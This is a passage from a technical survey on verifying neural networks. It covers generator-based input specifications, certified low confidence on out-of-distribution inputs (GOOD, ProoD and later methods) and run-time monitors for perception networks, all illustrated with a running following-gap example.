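Here q is the chosen probability, and r(q) is the limit that a random z stays within with probability q. F stretches volumes by the same factor everywhere, so the most probable values of z become the most probable images. With q = 0.99, the precondition covers the most typical 99% of what the flow model generates. The condition on z is also linear, which suits existing verifiers. In the paper's example, a digit classifier must be confident whenever it answers 0 or 9. The verifier's counterexamples were static without the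 flow model and looked like digits with it. The 99% is still a probability according to the flow model, which could be wrong about real images.

### A generator in place of a runway camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, use a generator to verify a whole control loop. (This is Sydney Katz, whereas the Katz of *Reluplex* is Guy Katz.) A network steers a taxiing aircraft from images taken by a camera on its wing, reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. Their generator takes four numbers. Two are the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and the other two stand for everything else that changes the picture, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. The proof works like this:

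1. Divide the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, compute the smallest and largest steering angle that the controller could choose for any image the generator produces there.
3. Work out which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeat.

The aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. If it starts with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds. Both guarantees hold for images from the generator.

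Katz and colleagues therefore tested the generator as well. For each of the 10,000 training images, they used a verification tool to find the closest image that the generator can produce. The test showed that one candidate generator produced only views between the dashes of the centre line, so a proof using it would have left out the views in which a dash is visible. They chose another candidate whose images came much closer to the training images.

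The images from a generator with few inputs form a thin sheet in pixel space, and a real photograph almost never lies exactly on it. A precondition that admits only generated images therefore covers about as few real images as small balls do. But generated images vary in the way real ones do, so a proof about them is better evidence of how the network behaves on nearby images.

The test also measures only what the generator leaves out, not what it wrongly includes. The first verification results revealed odd artefacts in images from the edges of the generator's input range, so Katz and colleagues narrowed the range of each of the last two inputs from −1 to 1 to −0.8 to 0.8, which removed 36% of the combinations. This hardly changed the distances to the training images, so it was probably harmless, but it means they adjusted the precondition after seeing verification results. They do not report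 how many failures came from unrealistic images.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) reports that generators were still the state of the art for image-based controllers and that no established method exists for mathematically describing the real images a system might encounter.

### Specifications about every input

Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, avoid describing the manifold by writing specifications that cover all inputs and compare several runs of the same network N. They add two small auxiliary networks, one that generates the inputs to compare and one that returns a number that is at least 0 exactly when the outputs are acceptable. The verifier analyses these and the copies of N as one large network. Boetius and Leue build the auxiliary networks by hand, rather than training them,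 so that they match the specification exactly.

For global robustness, the precondition on a pair of images x and x′ is

x and x′ are valid images, and |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

A specification that covers every possible array of pixels includes all images, but it also includes all static. It can't require the classifier to give the same label to every pair of nearly identical inputs. A series of tiny changes can turn any picture of a dog into any picture of a cat, so a classifier that never changed its label between neighbours would have to give every image the same label.

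One remedy is to limit how much the scores may change, without requiring equal labels. Another is an extra label ⊥, with which the network indicates that it isn't robust at an input. A pair is then acceptable if both images get the same label or at least one gets ⊥. Boetius and Leue point out that this still permits erratic behaviour on static. The label ⊥ works rather like the helicopter weight estimator's "validity=False", except that the network has to learn when to use it. (A network that answers ⊥ to everything also passes, so the specification needs a separate requirement of accuracy.)

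Comparing runs can work very well when the task has a rule relating the outputs for two inputs. For the following-gap network, an engineer could require that the gap never shrinks as the speed rises from 0 to 60 m/s. The auxiliary network takes any two speeds in that range and puts the smaller one first. N fails because it recommends 50 metres at 30 m/s but only 40 metres at 40 m/s. M, which agrees with N on all the training data, passes. This specification therefore distinguishes the two networks without using any information about where the training data lie.

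Such rules are harder to think of for photographs. Boetius and Leue report no experiments. They note that in 2017 researchers found global robustness infeasible to verify, but they cite later successes with specialised methods as a sign that this has changed.

### When the precondition is itself learned

Activation patterns and generators share a weakness. Training produced the precondition, so a proof depends on a learned model that may be wrong. The following-gap network shows how much can depend on it. Suppose an engineer doesn't know the range of realistic speeds and fits a generator to the data, with z running from −3 to 3:

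| Generator | Speeds it can produce | Does N(v) ≥ v hold for all of them? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 + 5z | 5 to 35 m/s | no (for example at 8 m/s) |
| 22 + 4z | 10 to 34 m/s | yes |

The two generators differ only slightly, and either might look like a reasonable fit to data between 10 and 30 m/s. If the engineer uses the second one, the proof is valid but doesn't cover speeds below 10 m/s, where N recommends too short a gap. The engineer can spot this omission by checking the generator's range of speeds. An image generator has no such range to check, so it is easy to overlook a missing kind of image.

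The usual reply is that proofs about small balls around training images also assume that real inputs lie close to those images, which is false for every MNIST test image. Engineers can at least state and test the assumption behind a proof that relies on a generator. Katz and colleagues tested theirs and found a bad generator. A proof that covers most of the inputs the network will receive, under a condition that has passed a test, is more useful than an unconditional proof about inputs it will hardly ever receive.

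This reply seems right, provided the test uses images that were not used to train the generator. Katz and colleagues measured distances to the training images, which is a lenient test. They also suggest combining the generator with small changes to individual pixels, which would turn the thin sheet into a layer of some thickness r. If a verifier proved the runway property for that whole layer, and 3,000 new images chosen at random all lay inside it, an engineer could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 further images from the same source lie outside. In the taxiing study, that source was a 200-metre stretch of one runway in a flight simulator, so even this result would not be evidence about a snow-covered runway.

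## Provably low confidence far from the training data

Generators keep static out of a specification. An engineer can also leave static in and require the classifier to be unsure about it. No digit is the right label for random pixels, but a classifier that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% has not claimed anything false. The requirement is

for every x in O, the highest class probability at x is at most c,

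where O is a set of inputs outside the training distribution. Static then has acceptable outputs, namely those that spread the probability over many labels.

A classifier with K classes computes a score fₖ(x) for each class k. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ(x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / (exp(f₁(x)) + ... + exp(f_K(x))).

The classifier's confidence is the highest of these probabilities. It is never below 1/K, so c can't be either. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021) states a similar requirement for networks whose outputs are partly random. The average probability of every label must stay below a threshold, even when bounded noise alters the outside image.

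VNN-LIB has no exponentials, but an engineer can avoid them by comparing scores. If no score exceeds another by more than t, the confidence is at most 1/(1 + (K − 1)e⁻ᵗ). With ten classes and c = 20%, it is enough that no two scores differ by more than 0.81. (As with the label ⊥, the specification also needs a separate requirement of accuracy.)

### Why ReLU classifiers become certain far away

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ordinary ReLU classifiers violate this requirement for every c below 1 if O extends far enough. The proof follows a ray, which consists of the inputs βx for some fixed x and ever larger β:

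1. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides. Within each region, every score is an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant.
2. A ray that leaves a convex region can't return to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one of them forever.
3. In that last region, the score of class k is β(Vₖ · x) + aₖ, where Vₖ is a list of weights and aₖ is a constant.
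4. If one class has the largest Vₖ · x, its lead over the others grows in proportion to β, and its softmax probability tends to 1.

The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same weights Vₖ in any region. Two classes can then tie for the fastest growth only along exceptional directions, so the result holds for almost every x. Hein and colleagues consider this assumption very weak, because normal training would hardly ever produce identical weights.

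To illustrate this, we can turn the following-gap network N into a classifier that outputs "long" or "short". The score for "long" is N(v)/10 and the score for "short" is 3, so the classifier outputs "long" when N outputs a gap of more than 30 metres.

| Speed v (m/s) | Score for "long" | Score for "short" | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 3 | short | 95% |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | short | 88% |
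| 30 | 5 | 3 | long | 88% |
| 40 | 4 | 3 | long | 73% |
| 50 | 3 | 3 | tie | 50% |
| 60 | 2 | 3 | short | 73% |
| 100 | −2 | 3 | short | 99.3% |
| 200 | −12 | 3 | short | 99.99997% |

Above 30 m/s, the score for "long" falls by 0.1 for every extra metre per second, while the score for "short" stays the same, so at 200 m/s the classifier's confidence in "short" is almost 100%. The assumption fails for negative speeds because both scores are constant there, and the confidence stays at 95% however far the speed falls.

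Dividing all the scores by a constant before the softmax, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only moves the problem farther from the training data. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because these distant inputs get high confidence.

Some other classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, have provably low confidence far from the training data. Each score in such a network is a sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training inputs. Far from all of these inputs, every score is close to 0, so each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues computed a distance beyond which this must happen, and called obtaining a similar result for neural networks a very important open problem.

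### Why predictions on shifted images often drift towards a constant

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues note that it doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel brightness can't exceed 1. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions on unfamiliar images often become less confident. They trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on shifted data, such as noisy photographs or sketches of the same objects. To measure the size of a shift, they trained a small separate model to tell the test data from the training data. The more easily it could tell them apart, the closer the original models' predictions came to a constant.

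This constant is usually close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For an ordinary classifier, that prediction gives each class its share of the training data. Ten equally common classes would get 10% each, which is the lowest possible confidence. But if 95% of a medical classifier's training scans showed healthy patients, the constant would be 95% "healthy".

Kang and colleagues also looked for the cause. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by weights and then adds constants called biases. The weights in later layers respond mainly to combinations of features that are common in the training data. These combinations are weaker in shifted images, so the products shrink from layer to layer and the biases increasingly determine the output. Kang and colleagues analysed this mechanism mathematically for simplified ReLU networks whose inputs have length at most 1.

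Both findings can be true of the same network. Hein and colleagues multiply one input by larger and larger numbers, so its products with the weights eventually become large even if the weights match it poorly. Kang and colleagues keep brightness within its normal range and average over whole datasets. The "long"/"short" classifier shows a similar pattern, although for a simpler reason. Its confidence falls from 88% at 30 m/s to 50% at 50 m/s, then climbs towards 100%.

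A tendency is also much weaker than a claim about every x in O. Kang and colleagues note an exception for adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to mislead the network. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, show how large the difference can be. They report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random real image gets higher confidence than a random outside image. Guessing would give 50%. For an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR10, the AUC against uniform noise was 96.8%. When they replaced each noise image with the highest-confidence image they could find in a region around it, the AUC fell to 0.0%. None of these regions contained a training or test image.

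### Density models that limit the confidence

Meinke and Hein answered the open problem by combining the classifier with two density models, which estimate how common an input is. Dᵢₙ(x) is the estimate for the training distribution, and Dₒᵤₜ(x) is the estimate for a broad collection of other images. In their experiments the combined probability of class k is

(pₖ(x) · Dᵢₙ(x) + (1/K) · Dₒᵤₜ(x)) / (Dᵢₙ(x) + Dₒᵤₜ(x)).

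This is a weighted average of the classifier's probability and 1/K. If x looks much more like the training data than like other images, the classifier's probability dominates, and otherwise 1/K does. Averaging never changes the order of the labels, so it affects the confidence but not which label ranks first.

Both density models are Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell-shaped curves. The theorem requires every curve in Dₒᵤₜ to be wider than every curve in Dᵢₙ. Far from the training data, Dᵢₙ therefore vanishes much faster than Dₒᵤₜ. The combined probability is at most

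(1/K) · (1 + (K − 1) · Dᵢₙ(x)/Dₒᵤₜ(x)),

which tends to 1/K. For any chosen margin ε, Meinke and Hein give a distance from the training data beyond which no class can have a probability above (1 + ε)/K.

For the "long"/"short" classifier, let Dᵢₙ be a single bell curve centred on 20 m/s with a standard deviation of 8, and let Dₒᵤₜ have the same centre and a standard deviation of 40. At 100 m/s the confidence drops from 99.3% to 50%, and at −5 m/s from 95% to 52%. At 30 m/s, the edge of the training range, it drops from 88% to 77%.

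A second result gives an upper limit on the confidence throughout a ball around a chosen input, by combining the largest value Dᵢₙ could have in the ball with the smallest value Dₒᵤₜ could have. Meinke and Hein took 200 noise images for each of five image collections and computed the largest ball around each noise image in which the confidence was provably at most 1.1/K, or 11% with ten classes. An attack within these balls left the AUC at 100%. The same attack always succeeded against outlier exposure, a popular method that trains the classifier to give equal probabilities on a large set of unrelated images.

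The paper reports no loss of accuracy, which is nearly true for four of the five datasets. On CIFAR10, for example, the error rate rose from 5.6% to 5.8%. The exception is CIFAR100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where it rose from 23.3% to 25.9%.

However, uniform noise is an easy kind of out-of-distribution input. Gaussian mixtures model photographs poorly, so they can't provide useful bounds near real pictures of, say, an animal the classifier has no label for.

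### Training with interval bounds

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, wanted guarantees around such pictures. Their method, GOOD, bounds the confidence on every image whose pixels all lie within ε of an outside image. It relies on interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in the network by a lower and an upper limit. For N at speeds from 59 to 61 m/s, the calculation goes like this:

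1. 2v − 10 lies between 108 and 112, and so does its ReLU.
2. 3v − 90 lies between 87 and 93, and so does its ReLU.
3. The difference is at least 108 − 93 = 15 and at most 112 − 87 = 25.

The true range of N is only 19 to 21. Interval bounds are valid but loose, because step 3 combines the lowest value of one ReLU with the highest value of the other, although no single speed produces both. For the "long"/"short" classifier, they show that the confidence is at most 82%, while the true maximum is 75%. In a deep network, the bounds get looser from layer to layer.

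GOOD makes the bounds part of training. On ordinary training images, it rewards the correct label as usual. On a separate set of outside images, it computes an upper bound on every difference between two scores across the whole ball around each one, and penalises large bounds. For one classifier trained this way on CIFAR10, the bounds prove that confidence stays below 22.7% for every image within 0.01 of a picture of a chimpanzee.

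Bitterwolf and colleagues summarise such proofs with a guaranteed AUC, which compares a classifier's confidence on in-distribution images with the upper bound on its confidence in a ball around each out-of-distribution image. A classifier without a certificate scores 0, because the only known upper bound on its confidence is 100%.

The results depend heavily on the task. Trained on SVHN house numbers with ε = 0.03, GOOD reached a guaranteed AUC of at least 97.3% against all four kinds of outside image. Its accuracy was 96.3%, slightly above the 95.5% of normal training. With MNIST digits and ε = 0.3, the guaranteed AUC was 78.0% against pictures of clothing but only 3.3% against handwritten letters. When the images were not altered, the same network separated letters from digits with an AUC of 99.0%, although it was not trained on letters. Its accuracy on MNIST was 98.7%, compared with 99.4%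 for normal training.

CIFAR10 posed a different problem because the outside images, taken from 80 Million Tiny Images, still included pictures of CIFAR10's own classes after some filtering. A network can't be confident about a dog in CIFAR10 and unsure about a similar dog in the outside set. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore applied the worst-case penalty to only the easiest 80% of the outside images in each training batch. This version kept the accuracy of normal training, 90.1%, but its guaranteed AUC was 42.3% against CIFAR100 and 38.0% against SVHN. A guaranteed AUC below 50% means that the upper bound on confidence for an outside image usually exceeds the network's confidence on a CIFAR10 image.

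### A small certified network beside a large one

The accuracy of 90.1% hides a further cost, because GOOD can use only fairly shallow networks, for which the interval bounds stay tight enough. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this restriction by splitting the work between two networks. Their method is called ProoD. A small network, the discriminator, estimates the probability q(x) that x comes from the training distribution. A classifier of any size estimates the probability pₖ(x) of each label, and the combined output is

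q(x) · pₖ(x) + (1 − q(x)) · (1/K).

Since pₖ(x) can't exceed 1, the combined confidence is at most 1/K + q(x) · (K − 1)/K. With ten classes, if q is proved to stay below 10% throughout a ball, the confidence there is at most 19%. This limit holds for any classifier, so the verifier doesn't have to analyse the classifier.

Meinke and colleagues first train the discriminator, using interval bounds for balls of radius 0.01 around outside images. They then keep it fixed and train the classifier as part of the combination. After training, the classifier itself gives low confidence on unaltered outside images. If an attacker alters an image to make the classifier confident, the discriminator still limits the confidence of the combined output.

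ProoD also removes the overconfidence along rays. The discriminator's last hidden layer consists of ReLUs, whose outputs are never negative, and training forces all the weights after that layer to be negative. If the layer is not constant in a ray's last region, at least one of these ReLUs grows without limit along the ray. The discriminator's score then falls without limit, so q tends to 0 and every label's probability tends to 1/K. The condition held in every case Meinke and colleagues checked.

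They compared the methods on CIFAR10, retraining GOOD with the same outside images:

| Method | Accuracy | AUC against SVHN | Guaranteed AUC against SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 95.0% | 93.8% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0% |
| GOOD (easiest 80%) | 87.4% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 53.3% |

ProoD does worse than GOOD against smoothed noise, with a guaranteed AUC of 38.2% compared with 72.9%. On CIFAR100, its guaranteed AUCs range from 9.0% to 22.5%. They are higher on a set of larger photographs of nine types of animal, where they reach 57.5% against flowers and 67.4% against aircraft. Without attacks, those two AUCs are 96.9% and 99.8%. The classifier's accuracy on the animal photographs is 97.3%.

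Better verifiers would hardly raise the guaranteed AUCs. When Meinke and colleagues attacked ProoD directly, the resulting AUCs were at most 1.4 percentage points above the guaranteed ones, so most of the weakness is in the networks themselves.

An AUC also summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a real system has to use a particular one, such as the threshold that accepts 95% of images from the training distribution. Meinke and colleagues report that no method at the time, including theirs, could guarantee a useful limit on how many altered images from outside that distribution would also pass.

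### Newer certificates and defences

In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) bound the confidence of large classifiers by adding random noise to an image many times and averaging the outputs. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every pixel, moving the image by a distance r changes each class's average probability by at most about 0.8r/σ. So if the average confidence on an out-of-distribution image is 20%, it can't exceed 40% on any image within a distance σ/4.

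Their theorem is narrower than this argument. It assumes a confidence above 50%, so its upper bound is also above 50%, which is of little use for proving low confidence. The guarantee covers the averaged classifier rather than the original, and it holds only with high probability because the average has to be estimated from a sample. Their complete system, DISTRO, adds a network that removes noise from images and keeps a discriminator like ProoD's.

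Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, also add noise to an image repeatedly, but they record how much the confidence score varies. They find that it varies more for outside images, so they raise the scores of images whose confidence is both high and stable. Their detector, ROSS, resists attacks in both directions, whereas ProoD doesn't stop an attacker from making an in-distribution image look like an outside one. They report improvements of up to 40 AUC points over earlier methods, but they measured these by running attacks, so a stronger attack could still succeed.

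*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives a certificate for a detector that updates itself during use. The certificate limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the detector catches outside inputs, since a detector that never raised an alarm would also satisfy the limit. The certificate held when the researchers disguised outside inputs by moving them towards real ones. But the share of outside inputs that the detector caught fell from 61.5% to 21.6% when they moved the inputs a quarter of the way, and to 0.4% at three quarters, though inputs moved that far may hardly count as outside any more.

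*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) studies models that answer questions about pictures. It defines a certificate that limits how far an attack can shift a model's confidence at any input, and reports that no method of extracting the confidence satisfies the certificate.

None of these three papers reports a guaranteed AUC that could replace ProoD's, so the 2021 figures are still a reasonable benchmark for certified detection. They are far from what a safety case would need.

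### Inputs between the balls and infinity

The proofs cover two kinds of region: balls around chosen inputs from outside the training distribution, and points sufficiently far from the training data. GOOD and ProoD give similar guarantees for kinds of image not used in training, but each guarantee requires a separate calculation for one image and its ball. A high guaranteed AUC on 1,000 flower photographs is therefore good statistical evidence, but not a proof, about the next flower photograph.

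The results about distance don't by themselves guarantee low confidence on images. ProoD's confidence limit of 1/K holds as an input grows without bound, but pixel values have a maximum. Meinke and Hein's theorem gives an explicit distance, but it must still be checked whether any valid image is that far from the training data.

The set O also needs a definition, and a collection of outside images defines it as imperfectly as researchers' collections describe the data manifold. For example, 80 Million Tiny Images contains dogs, on which the cat–dog classifier should be confident. Low confidence is the right requirement for an airplane. But if O also includes cartoons, the classifier must be unsure about a cartoon of a cat, which is at best a cautious substitute for the correct answer, "cat".

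### What the rest of the system does with low confidence

With the density models added, the "long"/"short" classifier still answers "short" at 60 m/s, now with a confidence of 50%. A display that shows only the answer would be just as misleading as before. The bound becomes useful when another part of the system reads the confidence, for example with the rule

if the confidence is at least 60%, use the answer; otherwise keep a gap of v metres.

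At 60 m/s this rule uses the fallback, which always meets the one-second requirement, so an engineer only has to prove that the confidence stays below 60% at such speeds. If the fallback alerts a human driver, the engineer also has to assume a reaction time for the driver.

The rule also triggers at 20 m/s, in the middle of the training range. N's recommended gap there is exactly 30 metres, so "long" and "short" tie and the confidence is 50%. Low confidence can mean that the input is unfamiliar or that a familiar input lies between two classes, and a confidence threshold doesn't distinguish the two. This is harmless if the fallback is a gap of v metres, but a system that alerts the driver instead would do so regularly in ordinary traffic.

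## Run-time monitors for road perception, and the limits of learning such a check

A system can use a confidence threshold to decide when to ignore a network, but the threshold proves nothing about the answers that pass. A monitor can also check, for each input, whether a proof about the network applies. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, built such a monitor for a network developed by Audi. The network takes a camera image and returns the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face there. Nobody can write a formula over pixels for "the road bends to the right", and the network is too large for a verifier to analyse from the pixels on. Cheng and colleagues therefore proved a property of only the last few layers.

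### A proof about the last layers and a check in the car

Suppose we cut the network N at a late layer. The first part, f, turns an image x into activations, the output values of the neurons in that layer. The second part, g, turns these activations into the final output, so N(x) = g(f(x)). The requirement is that if the road in x bends strongly to the right, N never steers far to the left.

A small extra network h stands in for the condition about the road. It reads the activations and answers 1 for a right-hand bend and 0 otherwise, and it learns this from images that people have labelled. A set S stands in for the realistic images. To build S, the engineers run the training images through the network and record the lowest and highest value of each neuron in the chosen layer. In the paper's illustration, one neuron ranges from −0.1 to 0.6 and another from −0.3 to 1.1. S contains every combination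 of values within these ranges. The argument then consists of two formulas:

- **Guarantee:** for all a in S, if h(a) = 1, then g(a) does not steer far left.
- **Assumption:** f(x) is in S.

A verifier proves the guarantee once, before anyone drives the car, and a monitor then checks the proof's assumption for every image. If the first neuron reaches 0.7, the monitor warns that the proof does not cover this image.

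Together, the two formulas show that the car does not steer far left whenever f(x) is in S and h(f(x)) = 1. This conclusion is about h's answer, and the requirement was about the road. The missing link is a third claim:

if the road in x bends strongly to the right, then h(f(x)) = 1.

Nobody proves this claim, and the monitor doesn't check it. Cheng and colleagues assume a stronger one, which they call perfect generalization: h agrees with human judgement on every possible input. Safety requires only that h answer 1 on every right-hand bend. If h also answers 1 on a straight road, the proof covers more images than necessary. But if h answers 0 on a right-hand bend, the network can steer left while its activations lie in S, and the monitor then raises no alarm.

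They also consider an imperfect h. Let γ be the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and h answers 0. The requirement then holds with probability at least 1 − γ. This figure can overstate how well the proof covers bends, because most images show no such bend. Suppose 500 of 10,000 images show one and h misses 25 of them. Then γ is 0.25% and the guarantee is 99.75%, but the proof leaves out 5% of the bends. An engineer also has to estimate γ from images, and the estimate applies only to future images from the same source.

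### Results for the Audi network

The data came from one segment of the German A9 highway, in varying weather and lanes. Using S built from these data, Cheng and colleagues proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that the network never suggests steering straight ahead on such a road, and they suspect that the proof failed mainly because of the network itself.

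Some preconditions could not be expressed at a late layer. When Cheng and colleagues trained h to recognise vehicles in adjacent lanes, it did about as well as random guessing. Their explanation is that a network with few outputs discards information that doesn't affect them, so the late layers no longer contain information about the neighbouring vehicles.

Separate ranges for each neuron were often too coarse for a useful proof because they allow combinations of values that no training image produces. For example, if two neurons always have equal values in training, anywhere from 0 to 1, their ranges also allow one to be 0 while the other is 1. Cheng and colleagues therefore sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest difference between adjacent neurons, which the monitor must then check along with the ranges. In the example, the difference is always 0, which rules out every unequal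 pair.

The same method works on the following-gap network N. Its two hidden neurons compute ReLU(2v − 10) and ReLU(3v − 90). At training speeds, the first ranges from 10 to 50 and the second is always 0. At 8 m/s the first neuron returns 6, and at 60 m/s the two return 110 and 90, so the monitor warns at both speeds. The monitor is equivalent to the range check 10 ≤ v ≤ 30, because the first neuron's value determines the speed.

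A layer that discards information can hide an unfamiliar input. Suppose the program averages two speed sensors before it runs N. If a fault makes one sensor report −40 m/s and the other 80, the average is 20 and both neurons return ordinary values. The monitor sees nothing wrong, although no training example contained such a pair. (The guarantee still holds here, but only as a claim about a car travelling at 20 m/s.)

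### A box for each class

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, use recorded ranges to detect images of classes that a classifier has never seen. Their monitor isn't part of a proof. It keeps separate ranges for each class, and a set of ranges forms a box in the space of activations. In their small example, the training inputs of one class give two neurons these values:

(0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30), (0, 0.39).

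The tightest box around the first class's activations runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. The other class's box runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. When the network assigns a new input to a class, the monitor accepts the answer only if the input's activations lie in that class's box. An input with activations (0.2, 0.4) lies outside both boxes, so the system answers "do not know".

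The activations of one class may form several separate groups, so the full method first sorts them into clusters and draws a box around each. It can also monitor several layers, in which case it accepts an input only if the input passes the check at every layer.

For the tests, Henzinger and colleagues trained classifiers on some of the classes in a dataset and then showed them all the classes. They used handwritten digits, clothing, small colour photographs and German traffic signs. They plot false alarms and misses separately for each number of known classes and give no overall rate. The running times are easier to summarise:

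| Monitor for handwritten digits | Layers watched | Time for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 4 | about 2 seconds |
| Patterns of active and inactive neurons | 1 | 17 seconds |
| Octagons (boxes with extra diagonal limits) | 1 | 121 seconds |

The boxes in four layers also caught more novel digits than octagons in one layer, with fewer false alarms. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also chose boxes over more complicated shapes, partly because boxes need less computation.

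By design, the monitor never rejects an input whose activations were used to build its boxes, and every warning is genuine if no further example of a known class could enlarge them. Henzinger and colleagues simulated this second case by adding the known classes' test images to the boxes. Detection barely changed. False alarms disappeared, but only because the test images were now inside the boxes, so this result doesn't predict how often the monitor would warn about new images of known classes.

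A short calculation gives a limit. Take n recorded values of one neuron and one new value from the same distribution. The new value is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1, so it is the lowest or the highest with probability at most 2/(n + 1). For a box over d neurons, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most

2d/(n + 1).

With 6,000 images of one digit and 40 neurons, the limit on false alarms is 1.3%. The traffic-sign network had 84 neurons and fewer than 1,000 images per class, which puts the limit above 16%. Consistent with this, Henzinger and colleagues had to enlarge those boxes by 10%. The limit assumes one box per class and recorded images that were not used to train the network, since a network may respond differently to its training images than to new ones. Given such images, an engineer can control false alarms without knowing anything about the unfamiliar inputs. No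 similar formula exists for misses, because they depend on what the unfamiliar inputs look like.

### Working backwards from the output

*Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) presents DeepInfer, a tool that derives a precondition from a network's weights. The idea comes from program verification. A program's weakest precondition, for a given postcondition, is the condition that holds for exactly the inputs on which the program meets that postcondition. For example, if a layer computes 2v − 10 and its output must be at least 30, the weakest precondition is v ≥ 20. The condition on one layer's input becomes the postcondition of the layer before it, and so on back to the first layer.

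A layer usually mixes many inputs, so DeepInfer uses a least-squares inverse of the weights to obtain a separate limit for each one. If the output is x₁ + x₂ and must be at least 10, this gives x₁ ≥ 5 and x₂ ≥ 5, which wrongly excludes x₁ = 9, x₂ = 3. The published rule is inexact even for a single input. For a layer Wx + b with output at least n, it requires x ≥ γn − b, where γ is the inverse of W. For 2v − 10 ≥ 30 this gives v ≥ 25 instead of v ≥ 20. For 2v + 10 ≥ 30 it gives v ≥ 5, which admits v = 6, where the output is only 22. The result is therefore a heuristic, not a weakest precondition.

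The postcondition in the experiments was an output of at least 0.95, which is not directly related to whether the answer is right. DeepInfer counts how often the inputs violate their limits on validation data and uses the average count as a threshold. It then flags a prediction as incorrect when enough inputs exceed the threshold.

Ahmed and colleagues tested it on 29 networks that make yes/no predictions from tables of numbers, such as medical or banking records. They report a recall of 0.98 for the more accurate networks. Recall here means the share of correct predictions that DeepInfer lets pass, and a monitor that never warned would score 1. Adding up their counts for each dataset gives the two error rates that matter for a monitor:

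| Data | Networks | Wrong predictions that passed | Correct predictions that it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 4 | 184 of 185 (99%) | 1 of 427 (0.2%) |
| House prices | 4 | 544 of 582 (93%) | 5 of 586 (0.9%) |
| Bank customers | 12 | 11,047 of 12,556 (88%) | 1,804 of 12,836 (14%) |
| Credit | 9 | 14 of 18 (78%) | 392 of 1,782 (22%) |

For bank customers, DeepInfer flagged 12% of the wrong predictions and 14% of the correct ones, so its warnings were slightly worse than random. Only for house prices did it flag wrong predictions clearly more often than correct ones, and even there it missed 93% of them. (The paper's tables also disagree with each other. For the fourth diabetes network, one lists 116 flagged predictions and another lists none.)

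Ahmed and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.88 between the number of violated preconditions and the number of wrong predictions. But the test sets range from 153 to 2,116 rows, and a larger test set tends to produce more of both, so the correlation is little evidence about individual predictions. The tests also used ordinary held-out data, so they don't show how DeepInfer would do on inputs outside the training distribution. On this evidence, I would not rely on it as a monitor.

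### Unfamiliar inputs that overlap with familiar ones

All these monitors learn their boundary from familiar inputs alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when more training data would make such a boundary reliable. In their setting, an algorithm sees examples from the training distribution and returns a detector. Later inputs come from an outside distribution with an unknown probability α and from the training distribution otherwise. If we leave aside the labels of familiar inputs, the detector's risk is

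(1 − α) · (false-alarm rate) + α · (miss rate).

Detection is learnable if a single algorithm can get as close as we like to the lowest risk of any available detector, and if, for each level of closeness, the same number of examples is enough for every permitted pair of distributions.

Suppose training speeds are spread evenly from 10 to 30 m/s, all on dry roads. The outside speeds, on icy roads, are spread evenly from 20 to 40. The detector sees only the speed, so it can't separate the two groups between 20 and 30:

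| Detector | False alarms | Misses | Risk at α = 0.1 | Risk at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag speeds above 30 | 0% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Flag speeds above 20 | 50% | 0% | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The better choice depends on α, and the training data contain no information about α, so even unlimited data on dry roads would not help. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable if every pair of distributions is allowed, α is unknown and the available detectors don't all classify inputs the same way.

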